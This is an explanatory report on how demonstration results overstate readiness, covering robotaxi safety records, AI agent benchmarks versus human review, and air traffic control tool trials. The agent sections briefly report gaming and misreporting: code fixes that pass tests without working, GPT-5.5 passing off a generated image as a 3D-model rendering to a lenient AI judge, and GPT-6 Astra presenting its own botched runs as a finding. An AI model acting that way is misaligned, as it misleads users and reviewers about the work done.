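Launching a service exposed problems that years of test driving had missed or failed to settle. In the most serious case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

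Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state, but here it added to the injuries because the software had not detected that a person was under the car. Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles without drivers, but that distance reveals little about how the cars handle such a rare event. A safety driver in a test car would probably have stopped and got out. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, so the public record of failures was incomplete.

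Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, but so many asked for help at once that the replies were late and some cars blocked the road.

If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every 500 minutes, two remote assistants will be busy on average, and a team of ten will rarely fall behind. If a blackout makes every car need a minute of help every ten minutes, the cars will need 100 assistants on average, and the same team will be overwhelmed. Nine years earlier, IEEE Spectrum had quoted Kalra, the RAND analyst, wondering what Google would do when a car met a situation it couldn't handle.

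In the same month Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had recorded about 20 cases, several of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Urmson had already shown in the 2015 talk how the software picked out a school bus, and explained that the car must treat it differently. The audience could see that the software recognised a bus, but not how reliably a car would wait for one over thousands of school days.

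Construction zones have been a known problem for even longer. Dickmanns's team concluded in 1995 that its next car needed colour vision, partly to interpret the yellow lines that German road crews paint beside the usual white ones. People took over from Brin's cars in construction zones in 2012, and from Delphi's in 2015. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways because of incidents in construction zones. A forecaster who had listed the places where the demonstrators took the wheel would have identified this problem 31 years in advance.

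### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that the gap between demonstration and readiness has closed in the places and conditions its cars are designed for. The company's researchers compared the rate of crashes it must report to federal regulators with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same cities. They based the human rate on police records and mileage data, and adjusted the injury figures for crashes not reported to the police.

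Their peer-reviewed analysis of 7.1 million driverless miles, driven up to October 2023 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, gave these results.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% |

The injury rates correspond to about 4 crashes for Waymo and 20 for human drivers, so the exact percentage was uncertain. In 2025 the researchers published a larger comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

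Waymo's employees did this work, although the company publishes its crash data so others can check it. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

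These objections limit the claim but don't refute it. The first study's estimate of the human injury rate would have to be almost five times too high for Waymo's rate to be no better. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The evidence is much weaker for deaths, because Waymo has driven too few miles, and for the roads and weather it avoids.

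### Where Tesla's service stands

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, almost nine years after its self-driving video. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Musk announced in January 2026 that rides without this monitor had begun, but Tesla seems not to have removed the monitors from the whole Austin fleet until August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). The evidence is only two weeks of data from the website Robotaxi Tracker, and Bonk (2026) presents the conclusion tentatively in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

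In November 2026 Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla carries passengers with no safety employee in the car, as IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reported. The others are Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Like Waymo, Tesla has remote staff who can help its cars, so "unsupervised" means only that nobody in the car is supervising.

Tesla announced in September 2026 that its fleet had driven one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo had passed 100 million miles the year before. Human drivers in the US average about two reported crashes per million miles, so Tesla's total is too small to establish whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

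Private owners are further behind. Tesla said it might deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not be able to use it. Many older Teslas may never become robotaxis. In 2019, Musk presented a new computer as powerful enough for full self-driving, and it is now in roughly four million cars. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, he has since told shareholders that a hardware bug leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth.

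## How far do AI agents' test scores fall in real work?

An AI agent can attempt the same task many times safely and at little cost, so researchers have measured its readiness gap more directly than a self-driving car's. They take work that scored well on a benchmark, or set tasks from real jobs, and ask a demanding reviewer whether they would accept the result. Reviewers would have rejected about half of the work that passed automatic tests from programming agents of 2024 and 2025. Other comparisons found gaps ranging from almost nothing to a factor of seven.

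### Code that passes its tests but not its review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent reads a description of each problem and changes the project's code to fix it. The change counts as a success if the code then passes a set of automatic tests. In a working project, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, a programmer who decides what goes into the shared code.

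In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference the maintainer makes. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

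To see how the maintainers judged good work, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers evidently differ about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passed the tests on 60 of 100 problems and satisfied maintainers on 24, the raw gap would be 36 points. The adjustment would raise the 24 to about 35, leaving a gap of about 25 points.

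The real results were close to those invented numbers. On average, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a pass if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

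The adjustment could make the agents look worse than they are. The human changes were already part of the projects' code, so a maintainer might have recognised some of them and accepted them too readily. But METR also favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a change.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or simply didn't solve the problem. The mix varied by model:

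- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a change passed the tests without solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 turned many outright test failures into changes whose only fault was poor quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

Clumsy code is a much less serious fault than a fix that passes every test but doesn't work. A maintainer can tidy the code or ask the agent to do it, but the false fix may reach users before anyone notices.

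The gap also depended heavily on the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Subtracting 24 points from every programming score would have understated the pytest gap by almost 20 points. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it's unclear whether the project or that reviewer was unusually strict.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions or feedback might have resolved many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also reviewed the code without their usual automatic checks, and their projects had solved the problems long before. Agents have improved greatly since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study is better evidence about how to interpret test scores than about what current agents can do.

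In 2025 METR ran a smaller comparison, with one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. The two results are not directly comparable because the 2025 tasks were much bigger. Their human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Automatic tests can also fail good work. METR's maintainers examined 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But people had already removed unfair tests from that benchmark, and other benchmarks reject valid work more often.

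OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench with 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the instructions. Others check too little and accept incomplete fixes, a problem that five experienced engineers, who reviewed each suspect task, found in 9.4% of the benchmark.

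If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be genuine solutions and others half-finished work, but the overall score doesn't separate them. The faults in the tasks don't necessarily cancel out. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation that developers switch to this benchmark.

### Freelance projects for paying clients

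Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how well AI agents do paid remote work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, such as a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work meets this standard.

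| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first score amounts to six successful projects out of 240. Of the failed submissions, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. Some had both faults.

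The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Press reports at the time, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

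The November figure comes from Anthropic, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Even the best agent fails on nearly three projects in five.

Better models only partly explain the rise. The benchmark's developers told Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and the budget per project had risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

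A business could give its agents the same time, software and critic, so the later scores better indicate what agents can do in practice. The 2.5% score partly reflected a poor set-up, so discounting it further would have been a mistake.

### An AI judge that was too easily satisfied

Human evaluation of a ring design or an animated film is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the same projects. The judge inspected the agent's files and the freelancer's, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as human judges had, then tried it on two newer models.

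| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on the model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at its geometry. Current agents, including both the AI judge and the agents it was judging, are weak at operating such software.

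The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. Its scores could help a buyer choose between two agents, but not decide whether either was good enough. Any automatic scorer that its makers checked only against older models may fail in the same way. It may be accurate for work with obvious faults but too generous when newer models produce work that looks better than it is.

### The choice of tasks

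In February 2026, Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compared the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks of economically valuable work, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
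| Origin | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI models | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Human experts | An AI model, using a list of required facts | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are all meant to measure professional work, but their best scores differed by a factor of 18. Some of that gap comes from comparing different models, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and its two scores differed by a factor of seven. Task length doesn't explain the pattern. Agents did much better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take people over three times as long.

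Benchmark design explains more of the difference in scores. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design and video work, which were weak points for agents. APEX-Agents gives an agent a collection of files, many of them irrelevant, while GDPval supplies only what the task needs. Vendors and sceptics can therefore each choose the benchmark that best supports their case.

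These scores are also out of date. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. However, Mercor has revised the tasks, so some of the rise from 30% may not reflect progress.

None of the three benchmarks lets an agent ask the client questions or requires it to know its employer's policies and plans. Epoch AI tried to include more of this context by testing agents on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

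The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that every piece of work would have needed revision or been thrown away if a colleague had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employer would have had to find this mistake before using anything in the report, so meeting most of the requirements saved less work than one would expect from the score.

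Models released since then have not changed the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both of those models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of freelance projects to a professional standard, but that test differs from Epoch's in two ways. Freelance clients usually supply everything the worker needs, while Epoch's work depends more on judgement and on picking up the organisation's style. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If a test drops tasks once agents master them, it will keep showing agents as unready, however many tasks they have taken over.

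### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even when the tasks and the scoring suit the job, a score can answer the wrong question about repetition. If an agent has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, two different measures follow for *k* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

Researchers call the first pass@k and the second pass^k. The two measures diverge quickly.

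| Success rate per attempt | At least once in three attempts | All three times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 92% | 99.9% | 77.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% |

The right measure depends on whether someone can easily tell that an attempt succeeded. A mathematician with proof-checking software can let an agent try 100 times and keep the one proof that works, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A shop can't let its agent try each customer's refund three times, so it needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

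Real agents don't make their mistakes independently, so their results can differ from those in the table. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks using Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The agent attempted each task three times and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

The one task the agent never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two were on either the same task or two different ones, so the agent must have solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks every time. That is 86–90%, well above the 78% expected if errors were independent. But it solved only 95% of the tasks at least once, below the 99.9% expected under the same assumption.

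This predictability is good for users. It may also be an improvement on the inconsistent agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, but 21 tasks in one programming toolkit are too few to show that agents in general have improved.

### Time horizons

METR also summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. Researchers time people on a range of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones.

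The horizon also depends on who does the scoring. In the study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. GPT-5's horizon fell from 39 minutes to 2. These ratios are much larger than the gap in success rates because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success shortens the horizon a lot. METR cautions that the estimates are unstable, since most SWE-bench problems are of similar length. But a forecaster who reads that an agent can "do an hour's work" still needs to know who judged the work, and at what success rate.

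The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these curves in 2025, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

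chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the model gives these figures.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

If a job allows one failure in 100, an agent that completes tasks lasting a long working day half the time is thus ready only for nine-minute tasks. Longer tasks have more steps over which errors compound.

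In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR measured about a fifth. Agents therefore failed on short tasks more often than the model predicts, probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length. So the table may be too optimistic about the strictest requirements.

The constant-failure-rate model does not fit the Remote Labor Index results at all. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed about 16% of the projects. If it had completed 16% of those with the median length of 11.5 hours, a constant failure rate would imply a 50% horizon of 4.4 hours, and Fable 5 would have completed about 85% of one-hour projects and 1% of 29-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety instead found that success rates were about the same for short and long projects, and if anything rose slightly with length.

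This is probably because agents failed these projects for lack of a skill, rather than by eventually making a mistake. An agent that can't transcribe music will fail on short pieces as well as long ones, but it may take only minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons are useful for programming, where longer tasks are harder for agents, but a horizon measured on code is a poor basis for forecasting when an agent will be ready to edit films.

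### Agents in the hands of working people

A benchmark score is an indirect measure of whether an agent helps. METR tested this directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

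This surprised many experts, METR later recalled, partly because the best models could then solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. A programmer who would need time *T* to do a task by hand instead spends time *c* on instructing the agent and checking its work. With probability *a* the work is acceptable, and otherwise the programmer starts again by hand. On average, the agent saves time only if

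*c* < *a* × *T*

For a one-hour task and an agent whose work is acceptable 60% of the time, the programmer breaks even by spending 36 minutes on instructions and checking. If the 60% is a test score and the true acceptance rate is 30%, the break-even point falls to 18 minutes. A programmer who trusts the test score and spends 25 minutes will lose time on average. The formula sets this point too low when rejected attempts are still worth repairing, as many were in METR's study of maintainers.

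METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but programmers in that trial wrongly believed AI had sped them up, which is still a reason to distrust users' own estimates.

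Companies have mostly put agents to work by narrowing the jobs they do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. About 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, and reliability was the most common difficulty in development. Waymo similarly narrowed its task by starting in suburban Phoenix. A forecaster who waits for agents to do whole jobs will miss when they first come into use. The survey is a year old, though, and agents now work for much longer without help.

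### What the gaps have in common

In each of the comparisons below, the lower figure reflects something that users require and the higher figure leaves out.

| Agents | Higher figure | Lower figure | Ratio | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five programming models, 2024–2025 | Automatic tests | Maintainers, adjusted | about 2 | Scoring |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | AI judge | Human judges | 2.3 and 2.9 | Scoring |
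| Opus 4.6 | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | 7 | Mainly task choice |
| Fable 5.1 on Rails tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time | 1.1 | Consistency |

Multiplying these ratios would not give a reliable overall discount, because the first two both measure lenient scoring and would count the same fault twice. A careful judge might also reject some of the jobs that an agent does inconsistently. The ratios describe particular agents on particular tasks, and the largest depends more on the choice of benchmarks to compare than on any weakness a user would notice.

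Unlike the other causes, missing feedback makes agents look worse in tests than in use. If maintainers accept half of an agent's first attempts, and each round of comments enables it to correct half of the rest, its success rate rises to 75% after one round and 87.5% after two. But that increase requires a person's time in each round. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index provides some of this feedback without a person, and it improved the results, though a critic that can't operate the design software will miss the same faults the AI judge missed.

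## What happened when air traffic control tools met bad weather, disruption and daily use?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and line them up for busy runways. Each controller watches one block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar screen and gives pilots headings, altitudes and speeds by radio. Between airports, two aircraft must normally stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A decision-support tool is software that predicts where each aircraft will be over the next minutes or hours. It may also suggest a speed, a landing order or another route, which the controller is free to ignore.

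In the simulations and trials below, the tools seldom failed outright when conditions got worse. More often, people had to do work that tests in good conditions had not revealed, or they made little use of the tool when it could have helped most.

### Disrupted arrivals at a simulated Los Angeles airport

NASA's Ames Research Center developed tools called controller-managed spacing for the airspace around an airport. Aircraft save fuel if they can descend smoothly along a fixed route, but in heavy traffic controllers usually interrupt the descent with turns and level stretches. With NASA's tools, controllers could leave aircraft on the route and adjust only their speed. The software gives each aircraft a landing time and shows on the controller's screen where the aircraft should currently be to land on time. If the aircraft is behind that position, the software suggests a speed that would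 correct the delay.

In NASA's early simulations, where only aircraft speeds varied, controllers managed dense streams of arrivals and met the landing times. They needed little coordination with each other because the tools gave them the necessary information. In 2011 NASA tested the tools with events that would cause delays too long to absorb by changing speed.

Martin and colleagues recruited eight retired controllers for this test. Five handled arrivals at a simulated Los Angeles airport, a sixth supervised the landing schedule, and the other two acted as controllers for the control tower and the neighbouring airspace. After five days of training, they completed 46 one-hour runs, each with two scripted events. One event failed to start, which left 91 to study.

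| Event | What the team had to do | Supervisor's average time |
|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency on board | Land the aircraft sooner if possible | 2 min 46 s |
| Pilot breaks off a landing, for example because of faulty landing gear | Bring the aircraft round and find it a new place in the queue | 5 min 15 s |
| Tower breaks off a landing, for example because the runway is occupied | The same, with less warning | 5 min 15 s |
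| Radio failure | Clear a path for an aircraft that cannot receive instructions | 9 min |

The team handled most of the events, which is encouraging evidence that the method can work despite disruption. But the result depended heavily on the people. The supervisor adjusted the plan about 60% of the time, usually only slightly. In about a third of the events, the plan worked only because a controller gave the affected aircraft extra attention and improvised. One controller, for example, sent an aircraft on a U-shaped detour so that another could overtake it.

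The tools could also stop working for the aircraft that most needed them. When an aircraft breaks off its landing and passes the runway, it loses its landing time, and the software can't calculate a marker or a speed without one. The tools work again for that aircraft only after someone enters a new route and the supervisor assigns a new time. In one run the new route never reached the software, so a controller had to merge the aircraft back into the queue without the tools.

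Disruption also exposed a design fault. The supervisor could test a change only by making it in the live schedule, which immediately moved the markers on the controllers' screens. During one radio failure, the supervisor swapped the landing times of two aircraft, studied the result for three minutes and swapped them back. By then a controller had slowed one of the aircraft and lengthened its route, so it could no longer make its original time. The controller spent the rest of the run absorbing delays. When the researchers repeated the run, the supervisor left the two aircraft in their original order and the traffic flowed much more smoothly.

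The remedy is a way to try out a schedule privately before the controllers see it. NASA had little reason to build one after the early simulations, because the supervisor's main task, rearranging the schedule, hardly ever arose in them. Under disruption, the tools succeeded less often and also turned out to need an extra feature and an extra member of staff. A forecaster who applied a percentage discount to the early results would have missed both needs.

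The 2011 runs were still easier than real disruption in one way, because the team was always expecting trouble. There were two events every hour, and by the end the team had dealt with each type more than 20 times on average, while a real controller may go a long time between radio failures.

### Controllers who compensate for wrong predictions

A tool that predicts when an aircraft will arrive needs a wind forecast and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends. In January 2013 NASA researchers deliberately introduced errors into both to find out how much controllers could tolerate. Mercer, Bienert and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*. Four retired controllers, with an average of almost 24 years' experience, guided simulated arrivals towards Atlanta. They worked in two pairs, each handling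 its own copy of the traffic.

In the 12 main runs, the wind error ranged from zero to 30 knots, and the typical error in the aircraft models ranged from zero to 12.5%. The controllers delivered 578 of 598 aircraft, or 97%, within 25 seconds of the scheduled time. At least 94% were on time at every level of error, so the tools could cope with very poor forecasts when judged by punctuality. The controllers' ratings of their own workload barely changed between levels.

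The safety results were less reassuring. Aircraft came too close together five times across the main runs and 11 further runs that varied the traffic, the tools and the size of the errors. All five happened in the seven runs that combined 30-knot wind errors with the largest aircraft errors. Mercer and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have been so busy correcting for the tools' mistakes that they overlooked a nearby aircraft.

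Five cases are too few to be conclusive. All occurred in the two harder traffic patterns, and two involved the same pair of aircraft under different call signs. Two runs with even larger wind errors, of 40 knots, had no such cases. But anyone who looked only at punctuality, which the tools were meant to improve, would have seen no problem.

A tool that is wrong in bad conditions can still be worth installing if the alternative is worse. In two runs with only basic equipment, similar to what controllers already had in 2013, punctuality fell to 87% and workload rose. Adding one function, which updated the predicted delay as soon as a controller entered a new speed, brought punctuality back to at least 94%.

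The experiment's wind errors were also easier to handle than those in real weather, because each one stayed the same for a whole 55-minute run. A controller could learn that the predictions were, for example, always too late, and allow for it. Mercer and colleagues expect that errors that changed more often would disrupt this learning. They also warn that a fully automated system, with no controller to notice the error, would probably keep sending aircraft wrong instructions.

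NASA had already explored greater automation in 2009 simulations with two and three times normal traffic. Software resolved routine conflicts between aircraft, and controllers handled the sudden ones that left only minutes to act. Bainbridge had warned about this division of work, which leaves people with the hard tasks.

### Trials with live traffic

Controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used NASA's Final Approach Spacing Tool in more than 25 rush periods during a 1996 field trial. The version tested recommended a runway and a place in the landing order for each arriving aircraft. NASA reported that the airport landed more aircraft per rush period with the tool.

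Live traffic is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but 25 rushes are not many. At an airport with eight rushes a day, they amount to about three days of operation, too few to include much of a year's weather. Even if the tool had caused no serious trouble in any of the 25 rushes, the rule of three would allow for such trouble in up to 12% of rushes.

A New York trial had a better sample of bad weather. When thunderstorms block a departure route, traffic managers must decide which waiting flights to reroute. In the summer of 2011, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE supplied 12 air traffic facilities with a prototype to help with these decisions. It combined storm forecasts with predictions of when each aircraft would take off and which route it would use. Because the prototype was meant for use during storms, a test in fair weather would have shown little about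 its readiness.

In *Data-driven evaluation of a flight re-route air traffic management decision-support tool*, Hall, Underhill and colleagues compared the tool's predictions, made half an hour ahead, with the actual take-off times of over 15,000 flights on two fair days and ten stormy ones.

| Measure | Fair days | Stormy days |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in take-off time | Near zero | Near zero |
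| How far the predictions for one flight moved in the last half hour | 20 minutes or less for most flights | 30 minutes or more for about a quarter of flights |
| Swing in predicted departures per hour, exceeded a tenth of the time | 8–19 flights | 17–55 flights |

On every stormy day but one, a tenth of flights left more than 30 minutes later than predicted, even though the median error was about the same as on days without storms. If a manager reroutes a flight expecting it to leave at 3:00 and it leaves at 3:35, the storm may have moved across the new route by then. Some predictions also jumped back and forth and came close to the true time only a few minutes before take-off.

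These figures probably make the prototype look better than it was, because Hall and colleagues left out flights that had changed route. They had a good reason, since arranging a new route can itself delay a flight. But the prototype was meant for changing routes, so the analysis omits many of the flights that mattered most to its users.

The prototype was installed at 12 facilities, but staff used it mainly at the one that manages the airspace around New York City's airports. Hall and colleagues note that unstable predictions can make people distrust a tool. They did not measure trust, however, and the other facilities may have needed the prototype less. Someone who counted installations would have greatly overestimated how much staff used it day to day.

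A later NASA tool made better predictions but had a similar problem. It covered departures from Dallas/Fort Worth and Dallas Love Field, which share exits from the local airspace. When weather closes some exits, queues form on the ground at both airports. The tool looked for flights that would save time by leaving through another exit. An airline that liked a suggestion could send a request to controllers, who decided whether to approve it.

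NASA first ran the tool in "shadow mode" throughout 2020, recording predictions without asking anyone to act on them. Airlines and controllers then used it for 300 days, from November 2020 to September 2021. *ATD-2 Field Evaluation of Pre-Departure Trajectory Option Set Reroutes*, by Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues, reports how many flights reached each stage.

| Stage | Flights | Share of the previous stage |
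|---|---|---|
| Departures | 363,944 | – |
| Eligible for another route | 216,391 | 59.5% |
| Predicted saving large enough to justify the change | 1,569 | 0.7% |
| Airline requested the change | 307 | 19.6% |
| Controllers approved it | 112 | 36.5% |

The predictions were fairly accurate. For the flights that NASA analysed, the tool predicted an average saving of 9.6 minutes on the ground, and the estimated actual saving was 8.1 minutes, or 84% of the prediction. The actual saving has to be estimated because nobody can observe how long a flight would have waited for the route it didn't take.

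However, NASA based these averages on only 86 of the 112 approved flights. It had agreed with the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to exclude the others. Some were statistical outliers, but in five cases the pilot refused the new route, and in two the controllers never entered it. Exclusions like these make sense in a test of prediction accuracy, but in a forecast of benefits in daily use, a refused route counts as a failure. If all 26 excluded flights had saved nothing, the average saving per approved flight would have been 6.2 minutes.

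The gap between prediction and use was larger. Only 7% of the flights that the tool identified as worth rerouting were given a new route. These rerouted flights made up about one in 3,200 departures, although the pandemic had reduced traffic and probably left fewer delays to avoid.

The tool offered larger savings during restrictions, when controllers had less time to use it. The average saving on the ground was 13.9 minutes for flights avoiding a restricted exit, compared with 4.9 minutes when there were no restrictions. But on days with restrictions, approvals followed requests less closely. Coupe and colleagues explain that controllers had too much other work to examine every request, and that the weather sometimes made the suggested route impossible. Controllers also had to operate NASA's tool separately from their existing systems.

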